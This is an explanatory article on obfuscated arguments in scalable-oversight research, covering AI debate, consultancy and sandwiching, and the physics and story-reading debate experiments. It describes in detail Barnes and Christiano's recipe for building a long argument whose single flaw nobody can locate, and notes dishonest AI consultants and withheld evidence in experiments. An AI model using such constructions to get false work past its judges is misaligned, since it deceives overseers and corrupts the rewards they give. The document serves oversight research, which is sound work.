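# Obfuscated arguments in the AI-assisted judging of long research work

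## How people judge long AI-written research with AI help

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and nobody, including its author, can say which. The term comes from scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim of that branch as supervision (labels, rewards, critiques) that stays reliable after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance. Much of the research concerns a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, who decides whether to accept a piece of work but knows less than the AI systems involved. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for the judge because the usual remedy, asking a second AI system to point out errors, only works if somebody can find them.

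AI systems now produce research that is hard or impossible to read through. OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Length alone need not prevent people from judging a result, however. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within about a day, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community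 blog.

Most research has no equivalent of a proof checker. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many decisions, each with several plausible options. It also has to respect rules that nobody wrote into the task, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Assessing this work takes judgement, and even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly.

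Developers can also use the verdict to train the AI system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and developers train the first model to raise the predicted score. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

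### Critics, debate and consultancy

The simplest help for a judge is a critic, an AI system that reads the work and points out its faults. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A critic only has to find a few bad lines, and a lawyer can judge those quickly. The paper cites some evidence that this works on a smaller scale. In a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues, raters with AI critics caught more bugs in model-written code than raters without them. But critics make mistakes too, and a judge who could not check the contract may also be unable to check an objection to it, especially one that depends on how two distant clauses interact.

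Debate lets another AI system answer the objection. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game in which two AI systems see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each system has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case. In a common variant, one system defends a piece of work and the other attacks it. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

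To test whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues use consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one of two answers, the wrong one half the time, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. They designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, with deliberate dishonesty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that consultancy can be artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not otherwise endorse, so the comparison may make debate look better than it should.

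Sandwiching is a way to test aids like these. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. The experimenters choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts, hence the name. The non-experts work with the system, using the procedure being tested, until they are convinced the result is right. They may not ask an expert or consult anything an expert has written. Experts then judge how well the non-experts did. Cotra's example is whether people with no clinical training can get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting clinicians or medical literature. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using multiple-choice questions with an answer key in place of the experts. Most participants did better with an unreliable chat assistant than either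 they or the assistant did alone.

Sandwiching is hard to apply to long research because somebody has to know the right answer at the end. Exam questions come with an answer key, but even experts may not know whether a two-hundred-page analysis is right. A similar problem already occurs with software. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied sandwiching to programs that non-experts request in plain language, and it used the requirements document instead of the finished program, partly because reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise.

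### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

Debate is meant to let the judge reach a decision without reviewing the whole work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a program's code) that one AI system has written and another reviews. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The AI author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is correct. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on), claiming that the library does not behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production environment, where the program will run, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

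Now the judge has something to check. Looking up a version number is quick, and whichever system is right about it wins.

The judge can learn something about thousands of lines of code from one version number because the reviewer could have objected anywhere and chose this spot. If the reviewer is able and wants to win, this is where its case is strongest, so a failed objection here is evidence that the rest of the code holds up. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments and counterarguments as a tree, far too large to show to anyone. A single path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree.

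They also give a cleaner example from arithmetic. Alice, the first debater, states how many primes are below some large number *x* and how many of those are below *x*/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Each round halves the range, so twenty rounds narrow about a million numbers to one.

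Bob needs to know which half is wrong at every round. He does here, because Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters' computing power, so he can count the primes himself. The code reviewer likewise knew about the library version. Without that knowledge, the debate could still go ahead, but Bob would be choosing halves at random and would usually end up at a number that Alice has right.

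Some versions of debate don't narrow things down like this. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes debates in which the judge should settle on an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it. The speaker conceded that this approach fails if the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. Much long research probably has this problem, so debates about it need to be narrowed down.

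### Decomposition, leaves and conjunctive arguments

A small invented example will fix the vocabulary. An AI system tells a town council that a new water pump will pay for itself within four years, and it gives four reasons:

- the old pump uses at least 90,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year;
- the new pump will use at most 60,000;
- the town pays at least 20 cents per kilowatt-hour;
- the new pump costs at most $21,000, installed.

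The town then saves at least 30,000 × $0.20 = $6,000 a year, and $21,000 / $6,000 gives 3.5 years at most.

Decomposition means splitting a claim into subclaims that are together meant to establish it. The subclaims can themselves be split, for as long as necessary. The second reason, for instance, might split into the manufacturer's test result at a certain flow rate and the claim that the town never pumps faster than that. The subclaims at the bottom, which are small enough for the judge to check, are called leaves. In this example, the leaves are about things like a meter reading, an electricity bill and an invoice.

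The pump argument is also conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one of its steps is false. Suppose the town actually pays 15 cents. The saving drops to $4,500 a year, the pump takes four years and eight months to pay for itself, and the conclusion is false. At 19 cents, the pump would pay for itself in about three years and eight months, so the conclusion would still be true, but the argument as written would not establish it because one of its steps would be false. Finding a false step therefore shows that the argument fails, but not necessarily that its conclusion is false.

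Other kinds of support are less sensitive to a single error. Li and colleagues describe a claim that a judge would believe if a majority of the papers in a field were correct and supported it. If two thirds of the papers in a large literature meet that condition, one bad paper doesn't change the judge's conclusion.

### Four ways to mislead a judge

There are so few leaves that a council member can check them all in an afternoon. Nobody can check every leaf of a long piece of research, and a false conclusion can then get past the judge for different reasons.

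The error may be an ordinary mistake. The old pump's meter reads 70,000, but the author wrote 90,000 and the judge missed it. Anyone who checks the meter will see the error, so a critic with enough patience should catch it.

A persuasive style may also mislead the judge. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasizing the wrong things, and that AI has "broken that signal". He said AI-written proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Length can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues report that reward models, the models that learn to predict human ratings in RLHF, tend to favour longer responses, and they suggest that raters who are tired or out of their depth may also fall back on "longer is better". An opponent can still help by pointing the judge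 to a false leaf, because polish doesn't hide the error once the judge examines that leaf directly.

An adviser may instead withhold evidence, such as the new pump's repair records. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the judges' errors in their human consultancies to this kind of withholding. They call it "obfuscating" the evidence, but it isn't an obfuscated argument in the sense used in the debate literature, because the adviser knows what is missing. A second expert with access to the same material can show it to the judge, which is a large part of the case for having an opponent.

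An argument is obfuscated in the technical sense only if it has a flaw that nobody can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano set out the problem in 2020, after it had turned up in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. According to Shah and colleagues, the honest opponent can then do no better than guess at random. More patience, plainer writing or equal access to the evidence won't help much. The author need not be concealing anything, since the author can't find the flaw either.

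An honest AI assistant could therefore be quite sure that a long piece of research is wrong and still be unable to show the judge why. A judge who accepts whatever survives criticism would then accept some false results, and if those verdicts serve as rewards, training would encourage more work of the same kind. Shah and colleagues list obfuscated arguments among the problems that "still remain" for debate, and they describe whether a change to the rules could avoid them as an area of active research. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, have since proposed rules that avoid the problem for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to individual subclaims.

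## How an argument can hide its flaw from everyone, including its author

Debate can fail if the best moves are too hard to compute, a worry that Irving and others raised some years before 2020. Barnes and Christiano added in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems, a debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument that looked much like an honest debater's but had a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

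### The conditions

Their account starts with two debaters who both know that a conclusion is false. The argument for it is obfuscated if:

- a small number of flawed steps make it invalid;
- it is so large that a naive search through the steps is unlikely to turn up a flaw;
- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

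Someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing what is wrong with the argument for it. Most people who see the classic proof that 1 = 2 are in this position for a minute or two, until they spot the line that divides by zero. In an obfuscated argument, nobody finds the faulty line. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), finding the flaw would take far more computation than either debater can use.

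A judge can't reject all such arguments, because a true conclusion can need a similar one. Barnes and Christiano describe an honest counterpart, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is true. The argument is complex, and so many of its steps must all be correct that a relatively small number of flaws would invalidate it. It is also too large for anyone to find such a flaw by random search. The dishonest debater claims that it contains enough flaws to invalidate it, but can't say where they are.

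An honest argument and an obfuscated one look nearly the same to the judge. In both cases the argument is complicated, and one debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it while the other says it is not. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest and almost always correct if it is obfuscated.

The honest debater might still have a good reply: "My opponent is as capable as I am and wants to win. If my argument had a flaw, my opponent would have found it by now." In the code review described earlier, a failed objection counted as evidence for this reason. So Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw. Perhaps the opponent would have missed it. Or the honest debater might not know whether the opponent would have found it, or might know only through an intuition built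 up from many examples, which is no use to the judge.

### How to build one

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for an obfuscated argument, the author starts with an answer to defend, true or false, and looks for a related subclaim. The subclaim should be likely to be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should be substantial enough that someone who assumed it, even falsely, could use it to support the answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The author then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

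Take the town's water pump again, and suppose this time that the old pump has no electricity meter. Two advisers both know that the new pump won't pay for itself within four years, because they have seen dozens of similar replacements and none came close. The dishonest adviser needs a subclaim that neither of them can check, and picks the old pump's consumption. The case for the new pump now has two parts:

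- the old pump uses more than 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year;
- if it does, the new pump will pay for itself within four years.

The two parts together imply something false, so at least one of them is wrong. If the old pump does use that much, the second part is wrong; otherwise, the first is. The honest adviser has seen other towns' pumps, but can't tell from them which part is wrong.

The honest adviser's difficulty depends on the consumption figure having a 50% chance of being true. If the chance were only 5%, the adviser would object to the figure and nearly always be right. If it were 95%, the adviser would object to the inference instead, and would again nearly always be right. At 50%, either objection would be right only half the time.

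Suppose the honest adviser objects to the consumption figure. The dishonest one then does the same thing again, perhaps by claiming that a seal is worn and that a worn seal pushes consumption above 90,000. Nobody can inspect the seal without dismantling the pump. Barnes and Christiano say that after many repetitions the dishonest adviser is well placed in either of two cases. Either the claim now under attack is true, or the adviser has collected many substantial false claims that the rules allow them to assume, because a debate follows only one branch and unchallenged claims stand. In the second case, with enough false assumptions, the adviser can easily defend a false conclusion.

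### A version in propositional logic

The probabilities in the pump example are rough guesses, but Barnes and Christiano also give a version in propositional logic, where one can prove exactly how many steps are false. The only symbol needed is ⇒, for "implies". The statement P ⇒ Q is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Let F be the false claim. The author picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither side can settle, and puts forward two claims:

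- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

To defend these, the author picks two more undecided statements, B and C, and splits each claim in two:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Every inference here is valid. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 give A, the other two claims give A ⇒ F, and F follows from A and A ⇒ F. An opponent therefore can't fault the reasoning, and any error has to be in one of the four leaf claims.

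Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. But A ⇒ F is false, since A is true and F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, and (2.2) is true because its premise, (2.1), is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion. Exactly one leaf is false in either case.

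Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2). If B is true, (1.1) is false and (1.2) is true. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false. Again there is exactly one false leaf.

| A | B | C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | (2.1) |
| true | either | false | (2.2) |
| false | true | either | (1.1) |
| false | false | either | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent coin flips as far as the debaters can tell, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Knowing that F is false doesn't help the opponent work out which leaf is false.

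The author can repeat this to any depth. To defend a claim S, the author picks a new undecided statement P and replaces S with two claims, P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S. If S is true, both of these are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false: P ⇒ S if P is true, and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S if P is false. (The opening split into A and A ⇒ F can be simpler because F is certainly false. Used on a true claim, it could create an extra false leaf.)

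Each level therefore doubles the number of leaves, but only one of them is false. After *k* levels there are 2^*k* leaves, each with a 1 in 2^*k* chance of being the false one. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves and twenty give 1,048,576. A debate opens only one branch, so for twenty levels the author has to write only twenty undecided statements, not every leaf.

As it stands, this example wouldn't fool anyone. F could be "91 is prime", and A, B and C could be about digits of π far beyond those anyone has computed, but a judge would ask what π has to do with 91. The subclaims in the recipe therefore have to be related to the question and be ones that an honest debater might use. The logic guarantees that there is only one flaw, but the author still has to make the steps sound natural.

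### The factoring example

Factoring large numbers is a case where the subclaims are plainly relevant. A composite number is a product of smaller whole numbers, and fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding those smaller numbers. One old test uses a theorem of Fermat's: if *n* is a prime greater than 2, then dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't show that it is 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, refines the same idea.

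Finding the factors is much harder. Nobody has published a fast way to factor the product of two large random primes on an ordinary computer, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on this difficulty.

Suppose *x* is such a product and Alice, the dishonest debater, says that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. If *x* is 91, she might use nine intervals: 2 to 10, 11 to 20, and so on up to 90. Her claims about the first two would be false, because they contain 7 and 13, and the other seven would be true. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that at most two of her claims are false, however many intervals she uses.

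Bob, Alice's opponent, picks an interval to dispute, Alice divides it into smaller ones, and they repeat this. Both can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that a factor exists somewhere. But Bob can't reliably pick the right interval unless he can factor *x*. If he could always tell which half of a range held a factor, about two thousand halvings would be enough to find a factor of a 617-digit number. The game resembles the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, except that there Bob could do the counting himself.

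Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Their dishonest debater makes two claims, that the number has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Following the 50% rule from the recipe, the debater chooses X so that, as far as either side can tell, a factor is about as likely to be below it as above.

The honest debater has to defend a proof. This debater reports that a primality test found the number composite, and defends the test by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies a composite result is always correct. The dishonest debater can then raise the honest debater's own objection, "I don't know which of your steps is wrong, but at least one must be, because my argument is good."

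If both sides keep expanding their steps, each argument comes down to a small claim that its author says is correct and the opponent says is very probably correct. The claim is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is wrong only on the rare occasions when the debate lands on an actual factor. Barnes and Christiano say that their debate rules could reliably separate the two arguments only if the judge checked enough steps of the honest one to be sure that none was wrong. They add that anyone who can check that many steps doesn't need the debate, because both sides could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them through.

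### Why this case is easier than most

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring would really defeat debate. The correctness proof for a primality test isn't very long, and Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in April 2021 that finding a mistake in it would obviously be much easier than finding the factors. If the opponent has looked for a mistake in the proof and found none, there probably isn't one, whereas the failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 is very little evidence about whether it has any. The further condition therefore fails, because the honest debater can explain to the judge why the opponent should have found any flaw. The judge could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on nobody having found a factor.

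This comparison is harder to make in other subjects. Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because energy arguments are generally simpler than mechanical ones, but she would have no idea which ways of arguing about quantum physics are reasonable. A judge who relies on debate will often be in that position. Even knowing the subject isn't always enough. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

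The claim that the judge can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones hasn't been proved. The researchers looked for a feature that only the dishonest arguments have and found none that holds up in practice, though several candidates seem obvious.

### Forbidding long conjunctive arguments

A judge could reject every long argument that fails if any one step fails. Barnes and Christiano answer that honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps all being right, as happened in some of their physics debates. They would trust a large argument only if random checking could find its flaws, which requires the argument to be either small enough for someone to find a single flaw or robust enough to be correct unless it has many. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, so a judge who applied a strict ban could not approve those decisions.

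More recent debate rules contain a more exact ban, based on an argument's sensitivity to errors rather than its length. In the majority-of-papers example from Li and colleagues, the author might say that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the conclusion, so the critic would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the critic can point this out, and the author then loses. They consider this restriction natural, because people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and yet changes its conclusion if one piece of evidence changes.

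This ban still has the cost that Barnes and Christiano described.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for some problems, every decomposition an AI system can find efficiently may be unstable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion. Their rules keep a judge from accepting obfuscated arguments but also reject some true claims about such problems, because the procedure "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments made via unstable decompositions".

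### Asking for the author's real reasons

A debater who makes an obfuscated argument didn't use it to reach the conclusion, so a judge might insist that debaters give the reasons that convinced them.

Barnes and Christiano reply that an honest debater often can't do this either. Experts rely on shortcuts and instincts. If the judge doesn't share them, the expert has to justify each shortcut or write out the argument without it, and either way the argument no longer follows the expert's own thinking. They suspect that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in far more claims than the expert could support to that level, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

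Barnes gave Filan the example of an AI model that relies on a heuristic that seemed reasonable at first and kept working throughout training. The model's real reason for an answer is the heuristic's good record. To defend this in a debate, the model could give figures for how well the heuristic did on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge whichever figure is wrong. But an efficient model won't have kept a record of how the heuristic did on every data point, so the opponent can't tell which figure to challenge. The real reason, when presented to a judge, is about as hard to check as Alice's intervals.

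A reader of *Debate update* suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, in language the judge understands, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's text. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

Another reader proposed that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agree that this is the obvious next step, but they worry that the honest debater's grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to break that feeling down into steps. Unless an expert can explain what is strange about the dishonest argument, it only has to look normal to the judge.

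*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way Bob could try to demonstrate the problem in the factoring case. He chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He then asks whether the product has a factor in a particular interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy says there is no factor when there is one, he can prove it wrong, and the judge learns that Alice claims to know things she can't know.

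For this to work on other subjects, Bob must be able to produce questions of the same kind with answers that only he knows, and Alice must be unable to tell his questions from the ones that come up in the debate. This isn't always possible. The post gives the counterexample of a type of puzzle built from a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It is hard to produce even one such puzzle together with its solution.

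Another difficulty, raised by a reader, is that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know" to Bob's test question while Alice maintains that she knows the answer in the actual debate. The reply was that Bob would indeed need some way to show that the two questions are similarly difficult, and that nobody involved knew how to formalise this usefully.

### How widely the recipe works

The logic example shows that an argument can have a million leaves and a single flaw that nobody can locate, but not that a debater can write a natural-sounding argument like this for any false claim. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that this may be possible only in particular circumstances, which people could learn to identify. The debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which happens to be easy with factors. In other subjects, the false claims might soon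 contradict each other.

The reply was that weaker forms are probably common. Someone asked for the best option may give the best one found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. An opponent with more time can often win such a debate by finding the better option. Factoring is different because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is very wide, so a little extra work gains the opponent almost nothing.

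Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano had written and looked over a number of these arguments, and that people could probably become good at producing them with practice. They hadn't robustly shown this by experiment, and she didn't think others should necessarily believe it yet, though she was pessimistic herself.

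## What debate experiments have found

Obfuscated arguments came to light in debates about physics problems that Barnes and Christiano held in 2020, with humans playing the part of the AI systems. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for these debates. Debaters tried to win by any means the rules allowed. Each time a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules to stop it, until they met obfuscated arguments, which no rule change stopped. Later studies are better controlled, and several found that debate helps judges, but almost all of them used short exchanges about questions on which an honest debater could find the error.

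### The physics debates of 2020

The debaters knew more physics than the judges and had thought more about the problems. This gap represented the one between an AI system and its human supervisor. Several people helping to develop the rules also took part in many of the debates.

The judges were crowd workers, and at first they judged badly, partly because they seemed inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The researchers therefore wrote a short screening test. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one physics problem wrong. These physics problems were much easier than the debate problems, so someone who got one wrong was unlikely to solve a debate problem alone.

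One of the debate problems was about how the water level changes when icebergs with different things inside them melt. A plain floating iceberg leaves the level unchanged when it melts, but one with a stone frozen into it lowers the level. Barnes called the problem deceptively tricky. Its wording could also be unclear, so the debaters could ask a "question-definer" about it, a person who didn't see the debate and knew no more physics than the judges.

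In free-form debates, a dishonest debater could dodge an objection by claiming that the real flaw was in the honest debater's argument, or by pretending that the objection had been about something else. A judge who didn't understand the problem couldn't tell which debater to follow. Barnes and Christiano responded with a fixed structure. Each debater states a set of claims and may object to the other's. The debate then continues on a single disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

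The debaters choose which claim to continue on, because the judge would only be guessing, but the rules deduct a small part of the chooser's score each time. Barnes explained to Filan why this favours honesty: an honest debater who knows of a real mistake takes a few deductions, reaches the mistake and wins the points back, whereas a dishonest debater who keeps choosing claims in a sound argument never recovers them. The deduction also stops a dishonest debater from forcing a draw by returning to the same question forever.

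Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. In the iceberg debates, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus the air bubble inside it in another. The judge saw only one part at a time and wouldn't notice the change. The researchers dealt with this through cross-examination. With AI debaters, the organisers can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. With human debaters, the researchers instead questioned a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement, or let the opponent replay the debate from there.

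The researchers also let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the answer at all, for cases where each claim was true but together they suggested something false. They changed how probabilities were scored, too. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The researchers therefore adopted a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so that a debater does best on average by giving honest probabilities.

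Most of these remedies depend on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. The clearest example is the rule that deducts points from a debater for choosing a claim. Against an obfuscated argument, an honest debater can only guess which branch contains the flaw, and so rarely recovers those points.

After all the changes, Barnes and Christiano thought they could still write an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they were studying. They published examples about the icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of subquestions in which the lower answers are supposed to imply the answer above. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. A reader of the ball example noticed that the honest debater had spread the doubt evenly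 over the parts, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

### What an honest argument looked like

Obfuscated arguments matter more because honest ones can also be long and unclear. Barnes and Christiano also published two partial trees of honest arguments, each of which had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement in the leaves was over a step that the honest debater considered about 100% likely to be true and the dishonest debater 96%.

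To favour the honest debater on such a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. As an invented example, suppose the honest debater assigns a step a 99.9% probability of being true and the dishonest debater assigns it 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the judge should side with the honest debater only if the judge is more than about 98.9% confident in the step. A sensible layperson who is 97% sure of a true statement about buoyancy would therefore side with the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect judges to be that confident.

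Another honest argument, for a problem with three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost at one node because that step had too little evidence behind it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, the buoyancy of the water and the buoyancy of the air. So a judge who sees a debater fail to defend one step can't conclude that the debater's answer is wrong.

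### What the physics debates leave open

Barnes and Christiano didn't say how many debates they ran, how often the dishonest side won, or how often it won with an obfuscated argument rather than something simpler. They thought obfuscated arguments were less obviously useful in the free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had plenty of other ways to confuse the judge.

When asked whether they had shown the transcripts to outside experts, the researchers answered "Not systematically" and said they would be excited to see somebody do it. This is a serious gap, because the claim is that an equally able opponent can't locate the error, and the opponents in these debates were a small group who worked together. A physicist new to the ball problem might see the flaw within minutes. Even if outside experts did find the flaws, that wouldn't prove that a model would fail to hide one. The researchers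 warned that AI systems might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it.

Barnes has since become less sure of what the debates showed. She thinks it plausible that her honest debaters used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She also thinks the recipe for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every claim. The debates are still good evidence that the problem can arise when capable people try hard to win under rules that already block simpler tricks, but they don't show how common it is.

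### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues studied whether an opposing debater helps a judge who can't see the evidence. Their debates were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. Each turn could be up to 750 characters, with up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for every extra round. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

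Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, against 74% of 96 consultancies with a single adviser, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This was partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but judges were right more often when the AI consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%).

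The researchers then tagged the causes of the wrong verdicts in the human sessions. A verdict could have more than one cause. Listed below are the most common causes and the one closest to obfuscation, a debate that even an attentive judge couldn't follow.

| Why the judge erred | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side didn't present important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |
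| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| A debater didn't respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The exchange was hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 4% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

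These percentages describe few cases. Judges got about 25 of the 154 debates wrong, so 4% is a single debate.

Practice or a small rule change could fix most of the causes in the debate column. For example, requiring the judge to wait one more round would have prevented the hasty verdicts. The table is encouraging for debate, but it has little bearing on obfuscated arguments. No category describes a debater who knew the other answer was wrong but couldn't work out why. Such a case was unlikely with these stories, because a dishonest debater had to argue around particular passages that the honest debater had also read and could quote. Even the largest category concerns evidence in the story that the honest debater could have used.

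Michael and colleagues wrote that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too early, in which case the judges were accurate partly because the lying was weak. They also said that such missed opportunities are hard to spot in a transcript, because somebody first has to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

Other reading-comprehension experiments, summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that very short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker language models judge answers about a passage they couldn't see, and helped them more when the debaters had been optimised to persuade.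 According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from debaters supplying evidence from the passage and not from judges checking arguments better.

### Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

An obfuscated argument would mislead the judge even if the debaters hid nothing, so experiments without a hidden text come closer to the problem. Kenton and colleagues ran such experiments in 2024, with weak language models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in these experiments than in the hidden-text studies. Carro and colleagues add that debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

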